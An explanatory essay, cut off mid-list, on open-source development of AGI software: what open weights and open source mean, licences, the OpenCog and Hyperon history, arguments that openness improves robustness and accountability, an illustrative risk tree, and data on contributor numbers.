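# Open-source development of AGI software: robustness, scale, academic participation and risk

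## What does it mean to develop AGI software in the open?

Open-source development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) means building it from code that anyone may use, study, change and share. AGI is an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. The idea comes from ordinary software such as Linux, the core of a widely used operating system, which many programmers developed as public code. Since 2008, some AI researchers have argued for building human-level AI the same way. They expect openness to attract more engineers and researchers, make the software more robust and give universities a part in the work. Critics answer that nobody can recall a powerful system once copies of it are public.

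People on both sides of the debate use "open" for different arrangements. A company may train a model in private for months and then release it for download, while a volunteer project may publish half-finished code and ask strangers to help. Outsiders get different things at different times in these two cases, so an argument that works for one may fail for the other.

"AGI" is also a loose term. OpenAI describes it as "a system that can solve human-level problems". In September 2026 the company presented its model GPT-6 Astra as the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Researchers have no agreed test for whether a system is AGI. The debate over openness therefore covers both the projects that set out to design a general intelligence and the large language models that companies such as OpenAI expect to lead to one.

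### Code, weights and training data

A conventional program starts as source code, the instructions that programmers write and read. A tool then translates the source into a form a machine can run. Anyone who has the source of Linux can look for the line causing a fault, rewrite it and rebuild the program.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, contrasts AI models with conventional software in its answers to questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. Humans programmed the Linux kernel, and developers can reliably rebuild the running program from its source code. A large language model gets its abilities in training, often in ways its makers can't predict or explain, and even they find it hard to repeat a training run.

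A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. A training program repeatedly gives the model examples from the training data, a large body of text and other material, compares the model's output with the examples, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). No engineer can find a fault by reading through these weights the way a programmer reads through source code.

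Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. It is cheaper than training a model from scratch because it starts from the finished weights, and a user who has those weights does not need the original data. The result is a fork, a separate version that began as a copy. Rebuilding the original model from scratch, or tracing why it learned something, also requires the training code and data.

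### What a project can open

A developer can publish some parts of a model and withhold others. A project can also let outsiders take part, by accepting their contributions or giving them a say in decisions.

| What the project opens | What outsiders can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Code that runs the model | Operate the model, if they also have the weights, and adapt it to other machines |
| Weights | Run the model on their own hardware, fine-tune it, pass on copies |
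| Training recipe (code and settings) | See how the developers trained the model, and repeat or alter the procedure |
| Training data, or a detailed account of it | Check what the model learned from, and build a similar one |
| Right to contribute | Send in corrections and new parts while the work is going on |
| Governance | Take part in decisions about goals, rules and releases |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A lab could disclose what its systems can do and what it plans to build next while keeping all its code and data secret.

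The most widely cited attempt to say how much is enough comes from the OSI. It published its definition of open-source AI in October 2024, when, as it put it in *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), the AI boom had produced "a flood of models" claiming to be open. Under the Open Source Initiative text, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer has to supply:

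- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data and the settings of the training run;
- information about the data, detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

The third item caused the most argument, because it does not always require developers to release the data. They must release any data that they may legally share. For data that is public or on sale, they need only list it and explain how to obtain it. For data that nobody may share, such as patient records, they must describe the contents and how they were collected in enough detail that a hospital could assemble a matching set from its own patients. The OSI argues that the law often lets developers train on data they may not redistribute, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.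 Opponents hold that anything less than all the data compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. They have a point about inspection, because a good description may be enough to build a similar model, but readers can't tell from it whether a particular document was in the training set.

Even this compromise rules out most of the famous models. When volunteers tried the definition on existing systems, five passed, including Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the research institute Ai2. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Grok, from X (formerly Twitter), failed. Two years later, *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026), a report from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, covered sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the OSI asks for. Fully published models do exist, but they are not the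 ones most people mean by open AI. Mozilla gives the example of a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, but it usually comes without the training data or the full training code. An open-source model has downloadable weights and also comes with its training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it. Nathan Lambert, who helped build OLMo, treats the two as regions of a spectrum in *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture at Harvard. He places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia publishes much of their training data and withholds the rest.

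The difference between open weights and open source matters to anyone who wants to know why a model behaves as it does. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study in which researchers put new information into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise or forget it. They needed the full dataset and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so the weights alone would not have been enough.

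A licence then sets what people may do with the published files. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute a model as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek's models carry the MIT licence, and Alibaba's Qwen models carry Apache 2.0. Custom licences add conditions. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is free to run, fine-tune and redistribute within an acceptable-use policy, but a provider that offers it as a service needs a separate agreement if its group's gross revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months (The Rundown AI, *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026). Kimi K3 has a similar threshold, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 requires a security review above $10 billion. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) calls Ergo's terms generous but says they are not an open-source licence. Lambert says the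 same of custom licences in general, and adds that courts have yet to test many of these terms. A permissive licence doesn't make a model open-source AI either. The OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in an earlier Mozilla report carried an OSI-approved licence, but warns that this did not mean they met the OSI's AI definition.

### Open development and open release

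The timing of publication matters as much as which files a developer publishes. Open development means building a system in public, where outsiders can see and contribute to unfinished work, whereas open release means publishing a system after its makers have built it in private.

OpenCog, a project begun in 2008 to build an AGI out of cooperating programs, is a clear case of open development. *Project details for OpenCog* (2009), an entry in a directory of machine-learning software, listed the code as "pre-1.0" and offered it for download. The code included a shared store for knowledge and a scheduler that let other people plug in their own algorithms. The project's wiki from the same period, *The Open Cognition Project*, carried a roadmap, a book-length account of the design, notices of weekly tutorials in a chat room and an appeal for help with the logo. Google had paid for eleven students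 to write code for the project over the summer of 2008. Someone who disliked part of the design could object to it or write a replacement before version 1.0 existed.

Moonshot handled Kimi K3.1 Pro very differently. On 23 October 2026 it began selling access through an API, a connection over which customers send requests to a model on the company's machines. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that day that the weights were not yet out but that Moonshot had promised them by 4 November. Moonshot released them on that date, long after outsiders could have influenced the training. Zhipu, another Chinese company, has published its GLM models in the same way, as a series of finished versions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that the French company Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks before releasing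 the weights in October.

If a researcher finds a flaw in Kimi, they can fine-tune their own copy and publish the corrected fork. This doesn't change the copies other people have already downloaded, and Moonshot decides whether its next model will include the correction. A fork also starts from choices about data and training that its author never saw. The OSI's August article notes that such choices affect many users, since about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on the sharing site Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads there.

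How much a developer publishes is separate from when outsiders can join in. A lab could train a model in private and then publish every file, which would fully satisfy the OSI's definition without giving outsiders any part in the work. Lambert describes BLOOM, a 2022 language model, as a large-scale, community-driven training run, so open development is possible for trained models as well as for hand-written code. In the same year, Meta released its OPT model with the training logbook, which let outsiders see how the training had gone, but only after it was over.

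A university can study or adapt a finished model whether it was developed openly or behind closed doors, provided that the developer publishes the parts it needs. But outsiders must be involved during development if they are to share the work of building the system or catch a design mistake before it spreads.

### From Hibbard's proposal to the releases of late 2026

The proposal for open AGI drew on two older traditions. Free software, which Lambert dates to the Free Software Foundation of 1985, was based on the ethical view that users should control their own computing. The open-source movement, which took shape with the OSI in 1998, argued on practical grounds that openness is the better way to build software.

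*Open Source AI*, a 2008 workshop paper by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called for an "open source design" for machines more intelligent than humans, to guard against corruption and let many people search for errors. Hibbard had earlier written an open-source visualization program. His paper also mentioned that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Ben Goertzel had become director of research in early 2007, was sponsoring an open-source AI project, which was OpenCog. Neither Hibbard nor the OpenCog developers had much reason to separate code from weights, because most of OpenCog in 2008 was code that people had written, and publishing it exposed most of the design.

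OpenAI began with a related promise. According to Fortune (2015), its founding statement of 11 December 2015 described a non-profit that would share any patents and whose researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code. The statement explicitly mentioned human-level AI and the need for an institution that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. OpenAI has since become much less open. Lambert lists its GPT models among those available only through an API, and Amazon (2026) groups GPT-6 Astra with the closed models in the tables accompanying its announcement of Ergo. OpenAI has therefore not released the weights of the system that it says began the AGI era.

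OpenAI has made at least one exception, publishing the weights of gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in August 2025. *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025), the announcement on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses the older and broader label "open-source", while Lambert lists gpt-oss among open-weight models.

By then other companies had taken over the field. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models starts with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 and continues with Llama 2 and the first Mistral models later that year. The first Chinese model on it is DeepSeek V2, from May 2024, followed by DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 in July. All four models it lists for 2026, from GLM-5 in February to GLM-5.3 in August, are Chinese.

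Meta did the most to start the practice but has not followed it consistently. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was its first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Four months later Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. In an essay published alongside them, Mark Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Fortune, 2026). By late October an open-weight Muse Spark was available under a custom licence.

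Three larger releases followed: Mistral Large 4 at the end of October, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November and Ergo on 1 December. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) ranked Kimi as the strongest open-weight model and Ergo as the strongest American one as of 3 December. He estimated that they were about three and six months, respectively, behind the best publicly available closed models.

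## Why would openness help an AGI project?

The people who first argued for open AGI had little direct evidence, because no AGI existed. They reasoned from ordinary software and from what tends to happen when a small group holds power in secret. They made several arguments with separate premises, so a reader could agree that openness keeps developers honest and still doubt that it makes better software.

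### More people looking for mistakes

Hibbard's 2008 paper starts from a dispute about proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute wanted a design for AI with a proof that it would stay friendly to humans as it evolved. The researcher Shane Legg answered with a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove something about the AI's intentions. Hibbard thought this didn't help, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, where Legg's result applies. His argument for openness then runs:

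1. Nobody may be able to guarantee that an AI design will stay friendly.
2. Without a guarantee, the best protection is for as many intelligent people as possible to search the design for flaws.
3. Anyone who cares to can study an open-source design.
4. The design should therefore be open source.

He added that openness would help even if a proof were possible. Outsiders could look for errors in the proof and check that the software met the proof's assumptions.

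Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, also doubt that anyone can guarantee the behaviour of a mind far more capable than ours. They support the second step with Linus's law, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," which the programmer Eric Raymond named after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Raymond's *Release Early, Release Often* also states the law more carefully. If a project has enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem, and someone, often a different person, will find the fix obvious. Torvalds told Raymond that finding a problem is usually harder than understanding it.

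Users strain a program in different ways and bring different tools and habits of thought to a fault, so a bug that baffles the main developer may be easy for a stranger. Adding programmers normally creates a lot of coordination work, because ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. But debugging is "parallelizable", as Raymond puts it, because people hunting for bugs mostly need to talk to whoever collects the reports, so a hundred of them need only about a hundred lines of communication.

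Linus's law is a claim about open development rather than open release, because it depends on frequent updates and capable testers. Around 1991 Torvalds sometimes released more than one new kernel a day, so testers wasted little time on faults he had already fixed. Many of them could also read the source and propose corrections. Raymond's main evidence for the law was a single success. He argued that if the law were false, a system as complex as Linux, with so many people changing it, should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. Comparisons of many open and closed programs are a better test.

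Bostrom gives a reason to expect that outsiders who don't share a team's optimism would improve its safety work most. Developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether their system works, but much less on whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves about safety more easily. Outside reviewers might also help make the AI more powerful, and if openness sped up both kinds of work equally, safety would not advance relative to the AI's power. Bostrom also warns that labs building on the same public code may all inherit a flaw that every reviewer missed.

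### Keeping the developers honest

Hibbard argues that transparency helps guard against corruption. Experts often act as agents for other people, as elected officials do for citizens and executives for shareholders. Agents may be tempted to serve themselves, and the people they represent need to see what they are doing to stop them. Superhuman AI would affect everyone, so Hibbard regards its designers and funders as agents of all humanity, whether they like it or not. He wants law and public opinion to recognise that role and to demand transparency, including an open-source design.

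Goertzel and Pitt are sceptical of self-appointed elites who say they know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They also doubt that a closed group can keep an AGI away from bad people. Someone may subvert its leaders, outsiders may use force, or a member may defect for money, for power or after a quarrel.

Secrecy has arguably worked for nuclear weapons, but Hibbard argued in 2008 that AI is different. Scott Alexander later used the nuclear comparison to argue against open AI. Hibbard reasoned that an elite with nuclear secrets has good reason not to use the weapons, since using them would destroy productive capacity and make the elite lose its legitimacy, whereas an elite that used AI selfishly would lose no productive capacity and would gain power. It could also use the AI to prevent anyone else from building one.

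*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) develops this into an argument about the balance of power. It supposes that developers have achieved "technical alignment", meaning that an AGI behaves as its creators and providers intend. A closed AGI would then serve its owner's goals, even if those goals were bad for everyone else, and other institutions would struggle to oversee that owner. If the AGI were open, regulators could use it to keep companies in check and consumers could use it to protect themselves. The Zuckerberg essay that Fortune reported in August 2026 is based on the same concern.

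Eiras and colleagues expect the difference between open and closed systems to disappear if AGI arrives before technical alignment, because nobody could contain an uncontrollable system of either kind. Openness would have to help earlier, by making that situation less likely. They suggest that it would bring more scientists into alignment research and reveal failures sooner, since companies have an incentive to keep extending their systems' capabilities, while academics have concentrated on testing them. People could also use open systems to monitor closed ones. These are hypotheses, and the paper calls discussion of AGI's risks and opportunities "highly speculative".

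The balance-of-power argument also works only if many people could run the system. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, describes how AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centres. A government could afford to run an AGI that needed a data centre, but a consumer group probably couldn't, even with a free copy of the weights.

Preventing corruption may not require publishing the code. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, points to Volkswagen, which used trade secrecy to hide what its emissions software did. But an inspector with access to that code could have exposed the deception without giving everyone a copy. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, supported transparency about what AI is used for and how it works, but thought that open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous. She was writing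 in *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016), a discussion on the mailing list for a petition that Hibbard had helped to start. The corruption argument is therefore a strong reason to let outsiders inspect a system, but a weaker reason to let them copy it.

### Kernels, forks and commercial goals

*Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the article by Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues that launched the petition, claimed that no company or government lab can match the range of backgrounds in a large open-source project. It argued that this diversity tends to produce a more robust system. Many readers objected that the article was proposing to hand AGI to anyone who wanted it.

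Goertzel (2016), in *Transparent AGI*, replied that this objection takes the AGI as given and is only about who should hold it. He conceded that, for any particular system, a well-chosen group might be the safest owner. But how people develop an AGI also affects what it becomes, so he thought the real choice might be between a worse AGI owned by a closed group and a better one owned by nobody.

Goertzel expected the open project to be better partly because he thinks building AGI resembles building an operating-system kernel such as Linux. Companies have usually been better at polishing user interfaces, while open projects have done well at kernels and machine-learning libraries, which take deep expertise. An AGI would also have to cope with people's peculiarities, but Goertzel expected it to learn these rather than have them programmed in one by one. The analogy is reasonable in terms of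 difficulty, but it leaves out cost. A volunteer can rebuild and test a kernel on a home computer, whereas training a leading language model takes a data centre.

Goertzel argues that even if a small, brilliant and well-meaning team would do better than a crowd, it could fork the public code, use everyone else's work and perfect its own version. This is a good argument about quality, but people with worse intentions could fork the code too. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge this danger, but take some comfort from the fact that terrorist groups have made little use of public knowledge about dangerous technologies, apparently because the people who join them usually can't turn it into working systems. They also admit that nobody knows how much protection this gives.

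Goertzel also argued that the staff of even a company with decent aims will overlook some promising directions and some risks because the company has products to sell. He did not think the big companies could simply buy up the competition, because some open developers were too idealistic to sell and others, "like the folks behind OpenAI", were already rich.

OpenAI turned out to be a poor example of openness. In January 2016, two months before Goertzel's post, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. In a longer extract, published in VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*, he called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) published the email in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* and explained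 that by early 2017 it had realised it would need billions of dollars a year. Goertzel had partly anticipated this, warning in his online reading list on open AGI that OpenAI had not committed to long-term openness. Bostrom makes the general point that a project free to close later has made no credible promise to share advanced AI. Early openness can still help people find bugs, but it can't secure a balance of power once AGI exists.

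The early advocates acknowledged that they had little evidence of their own. Hibbard offered what he called anecdotal evidence from Vis5D, a visualization program he made open source in 1989. None of his fears came true, and its mailing lists never had a flame war, while a proprietary system in his department produced mistrust and technical problems. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they would not try to argue "rigorously" for openness and that nobody could yet weigh collective intelligence against the risk of a malicious fork. Goertzel has since attempted a more rigorous argument, in "seven hinges", in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*. He favours an open, decentralised approach built on Hyperon, a system that grew out of his own work, so he has a stake in the conclusion.

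### One secret design or many parts?

Goertzel, following Hibbard, thought the choice between open and closed development depends heavily on what the first AGI looks like. If it is a fairly small and simple design that gives anyone who "knows the trick" a dramatic advantage, he accepted that there is a reasonable argument for secrecy, provided one trusts the people who hold the secret. If it instead emerges from many software components that do different jobs in different ways, a large community could contribute a great deal, including to parts that no company considers important for its business. Secrecy would also be harder to maintain in that case, because the work would take years and employees would move between companies.

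*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) describes the danger in the single-design case. A careful researcher, Dr. Good, discovers the principles of superintelligent AI and publishes them, but holds off building it until the safety tests are done. Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and runs them on a supercomputer that same day, so the most careless person in the world determines when the AI gets built. Alexander thought this would probably end in disaster if AI can go from below human level to far above it very quickly and is hard to control.

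The story assumes that Dr. Amoral lacked little besides the plans. Hibbard rejected that premise in 2016. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions have and to already use them fairly efficiently, which would leave little room for a sudden leap. Such systems would be hard to hide, so governments could find and stop secret ones if the public demanded it.

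Bostrom shows that openness affects which group is likely to build AGI first. If every group works in secret, each must make all the discoveries itself, and a group twice as large has more than twice the chance of finishing first, unless the design is very simple. If all groups share their ideas, the winner may need to add only one final insight, and a group's chance is roughly proportional to its size. Small groups, careful or careless, therefore have their best chance when ideas are shared and only one more is needed.

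Research on language models gives some idea of which picture fits today's systems. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied why models came to need less computation for the same performance between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, and found that most of these reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two each. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 models, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold and attributed 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data.

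Two ideas produced most of the gains, which looks more like Goertzel's trick than his community of components, but researchers had published both ideas. Large developers also benefited the most from them. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues ran these experiments on models with at most 29 million weights, so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

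Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for secret methods directly. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related each model's score on a broad knowledge test to its training computation, its release period and its developer. Whatever these three factors left unexplained counted as specific to the model. The best model at the start of the period was Meta's Llama 2 70B and the best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Between them the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5:

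| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- |
| More training computation | +2.9 |
| Progress shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Difference between the two companies' methods | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual models | −1.3 |

The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. Private know-how mattered most for making small models efficient, where some developers got far more out of the same computation than others. Among the most capable models, scale mattered much more. Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of the computation behind some closed models, and they initially left out reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering. When they added ten of these, scale counted for somewhat less but remained the largest factor.

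Today's systems therefore fit neither of Goertzel's pictures well. Companies keep some methods secret, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that these may include particular combinations of models, hardware and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Outsiders could improve separate parts of the scaffolding, but not of the trained model's weights. The most important ideas are already public, which weakens the argument for secrecy. The main thing missing is computation, which weakens the argument that a large community would build a better system. Better ideas may not change this soon. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that even a leap in algorithms would not bring unlimited advances until developers had the computation to use the new algorithms.

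Hibbard's 2016 forecast has proved more accurate. He expected a few large AIs, built by the few institutions that could afford them, and wanted transparency mainly so that the public could oversee those institutions.

Goertzel can reply that large language models are not the AGI he has in mind. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* he describes projects that each aim to build something that "scaling alone is not going to produce". If he is right, the many-components case may still prove correct. But so far, large trained models have progressed much further than any system built on the OpenCog pattern.

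### A decision tree with invented numbers

In his post, Goertzel listed three ways AGI development could go wrong. A malicious group could get hold of an AGI, a well-meaning group could lose control of events, or a group with narrow commercial or military goals could lose control of them. He thought openness would make the first more likely and the other two less likely.

In a simple version of the tree, the first danger is "misuse" and the other two are combined as "accident". All the numbers here are invented. In this tree, at most one of the two outcomes can happen, so their probabilities can be added.

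| Choice | Misuse | Accident | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed development | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Open development | 8% | 5% | 13% |

On these numbers, openness halves the risk of an accident, from 10% to 5%, but raises the risk of misuse by six percentage points, so the total risk is higher. Openness would lower the total only if it cut the accident risk to below 4%. This comparison treats accident and misuse as mutually exclusive. If they were independent, the total would still be higher with openness, at 12.6% compared with 11.8% without it.

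Goertzel's claim that secrets leak adds a branch to the tree. Suppose the 2% applies only while the secret holds, and that after a leak the risk of misuse rises to 8%, as if the project had been open. If the chance of a leak is *q*, the closed total becomes 12% plus 6*q* percentage points, so openness has the lower total whenever *q* is above one in six. Treating a leak as equivalent to open release favours openness, because a thief may not share the stolen copy, whereas a public release reaches everyone.

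The comparison also depends on the form AGI takes. In the case without leaks, suppose that openness cuts the accident risk from 10% to 3% if AGI has many components, but only to 9% if it depends on a single design. The total risk of open development is then 11% in the first case and 17% in the second, compared with 12% for closed development in both. With these figures, openness is safer only if the probability that AGI will have many components is more than five-sixths.

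Alexander's Dr. Amoral raises a problem with the accident figure for open development. Public review might make the main project very safe, but the figure must also cover every fork. If ten groups each ran their own version, with an independent 1% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident would be 9.6%, almost as high as the table's figure for closed development. The closed figure must include rival labs in the same way, so the comparison depends heavily on how many groups could afford to run an AGI.

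## Does opening a project bring in more engineers and researchers?

The arguments for open AGI assume that people will join open projects. Linus's law depends on testers and co-developers, and Goertzel's picture of an AGI with many components depends on a community willing to build them. OpenCog is the most direct test of this assumption, because its founders published an AGI design in 2008 partly to recruit such a community, and anyone can look up who has contributed code since.

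### OpenCog's students, funders and volunteers

OpenCog began when Goertzel's company Novamente published large parts of its own system. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) explains that the name stood for open collaboration "among a large community" as well as for open code. The start was promising. OpenCog reported that 30 people came to its developer meeting in October 2008, some of them because of the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI.

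Google funded the eleven students that summer through Google Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software. The stipend was $4,500 for three months, according to an announcement on Open Hub, a site that compiles statistics on public code. According to the Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), Filip Maric rewrote the core of a program that works out the grammar of English sentences. His version found the best reading of a sentence faster, but it needed a couple more months of work. Cesar Maracondes moved Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a system for reasoning with uncertain facts, from a proprietary codebase into OpenCog. The most successful students had taken on "summer sized chunks" that were useful on their own and fitted into the larger design.

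The following year, OpenCog's second, about 50 people applied and Google paid for nine. The organisers chose them partly according to which mentors were free.

The Singularity Institute sponsored OpenCog in 2008 but later stopped supporting it. The project also received funding or other support from the Hong Kong government, Hong Kong Polytechnic University, a foundation of the financier Jeffrey Epstein, and Hanson Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Sophia.

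Open Hub counts 173 developers over the history of OpenCog's main codebase, but only one in the most recent twelve months it analysed. OpenCog has marked that codebase as obsolete since 2021, having moved the most useful parts elsewhere. It warns that some of the remaining code won't compile and is "in the process of bit-rotting", and says that the code is very far from an AGI. PLN, which Maracondes spent his summer moving, is now on OpenCog's list of "Fossils", experiments that its developers found educational but unworkable.

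One part, the system's knowledge store AtomSpace, is still "active, stable and supported" according to the same page, which lists Linas Vepstas as the contact. Vepstas wrote OpenCog's pattern matcher, which searches this store, and Goertzel counts it among the community's significant contributions. But few people work alongside him. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / opencog / atomspace issue stats* lists 37 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) over one year, from two authors. Under the heading "Help wanted", OpenCog says that its commercial projects "don't pay the bills" and that it has far more ideas than time or money.

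Goertzel said in 2023 that OpenCog had "pretty much failed" to build a large community, although it had attracted a few brilliant developers. He attributed this to software that was hard to use, a lack of simple and exciting demonstrations for newcomers to build on, and how few people were interested in AGI at the time. Opening the project brought in people whom a small company might never have found, but too few stayed to replace those who left.

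### Hyperon's claims and its contributor numbers

Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, is a rewrite that began around 2020 because the old system was slow and awkward to use. It has a new AtomSpace and its own programming language, MeTTa. Goertzel and colleagues admitted in 2023 that, although the code was public, a small group connected with SingularityNET and TrueAGI had done most of the work in a "somewhat insular manner". They planned to release an early version at the end of March 2024 and then campaign to attract developers. Because AGI had become fashionable, they expected recruitment to be easier than it had been for OpenCog.

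Contributor numbers, however, fell. Open Hub counted 16 contributors to *hyperon-experimental*, the repository for the MeTTa language, in the year to June 2025, seven fewer than the year before. Commits, the individual changes saved to the code, fell by 36% to 928. A later Open Hub count found 13 active contributors. These figures don't show growth in participation, but they understate the whole team because Hyperon's developers also work in other repositories, and a language may need fewer changes as it matures.

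In November 2025 the ASI Alliance, which consists of SingularityNET and two other companies that combine AI with blockchains, presented Hyperon Alpha 1 in Lisbon. Goertzel announced "extremely fast and scalable" versions of AtomSpace and MeTTa. The announcement included no speeds, sizes or comparisons with other software. The announcement also introduced a test network on which independent AI systems are meant to cooperate. Sandra (2025) asked on Hyperon's forum whether the framework could run on that network, and the first reply was "not yet". An undated copy of the forum has sixteen categories and four discussion topics in total, though the developers may talk mostly elsewhere.

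By 2026 the project had a working agent, OmegaClaw, which connects large language models to Hyperon's memory and reasoning tools. Goertzel calls it "not yet an AGI" in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*. He proposes to improve it by adding one mechanism at a time and measuring the effect, but while planning this, he and his colleagues realised they didn't yet have the tests it would require. Goertzel nevertheless wrote the same year that human-level AGI could arrive in 12 to 18 months, though he allowed that it might take 36 to 48. He was recruiting managers, researchers and investors for a new organisation, OpenBGI, and expected the people who would build on Hyperon to "number in the thousands". No published test result supports the shorter forecast, and the MeTTa repository has had only dozens of contributors.

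Open projects can attract many developers when they offer something developers want. For example, OpenClaw, a framework for AI agents that people can run with existing language models, had 600 contributors less than three months after its first commit (Willison, 2026).

| Code | Period | Contributors | Commits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCog, main repository | Whole history | 173 | 28,901 |
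| OpenCog's AtomSpace | Year to January 2025 | 1 | 667 |
| OpenCog's AtomSpace | Year to January 2026 | 3 | 2,807 |
| Hyperon's MeTTa | Year to June 2024 | 23 | 1,458 |
| Hyperon's MeTTa | Year to June 2025 | 16 | 928 |
| OpenClaw | November 2025 to February 2026 | 600 | 10,000 |

In the AtomSpace rows, from Open Hub, the number of commits quadrupled while the number of people rose from one to three, so output can be a misleading measure of a community.

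OpenCog, Hyperon and OpenClaw all published their code, so openness can't explain why OpenClaw drew so many more people. OpenClaw was useful at once because it relied on models that companies had already trained. Hyperon's main benefit depends on many unfinished parts eventually working together. Goertzel seems to have learned from this, since he describes OmegaClaw as "OpenClaw-esque". But OpenClaw's contributors work on scaffolding and don't change the model itself.

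### A few people write most of the code

Even successful open-source projects depend on a small core of contributors. Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb reconstructed the work on the Apache web server from its mailing lists, code history and problem reports in *Two Case Studies of Open Source Software Development* (2002). Nearly 400 people had contributed code, but the 15 most active had made 83% of the changes and written 88% of the added lines. The wider community contributed more to repairs, where the top 15 made 66% of the changes. About 3,000 people had submitted problem reports.

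The three researchers proposed a general pattern based on Apache, in which 10 to 15 people write about 80% of the new features, roughly ten times as many fix faults, and ten times as many again report them. They then examined Mozilla, the browser project that grew out of Netscape's commercial code. Its core groups were larger, and it coordinated them with more formal rules, including named owners for parts of the code and compulsory reviews. Two projects are a small sample, and both were unusually successful, but an AGI project that followed the same pattern would gain many more testers than designers. The next section discusses whether those testers make software sturdier.

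AI models attract even less joint work. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) analysed activity on Hugging Face across about 348,000 models, 66,000 datasets and 157,000 demonstration apps. More than 70% of the models had no downloads, while 1% accounted for 99% of all downloads. When it came to working on models, 89% of developers had no collaborators. Forking is probably part of the reason. Someone who fine-tunes a model can publish the result as a new one, whereas a programmer who fixes a fault in Linux has good reason to send the fix back, since otherwise they must reapply it to every new version.

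Advocates often cite a much larger number for the benefits of openness. The Open Source Initiative, for example, puts the "demand-side value" of open-source software at $8.8 trillion. The estimate comes from *The Value of Open Source Software*, by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024), who calculated what it would cost to replace the software:

1. They identified the open-source packages that companies use, from scans of companies' own code and of public websites.
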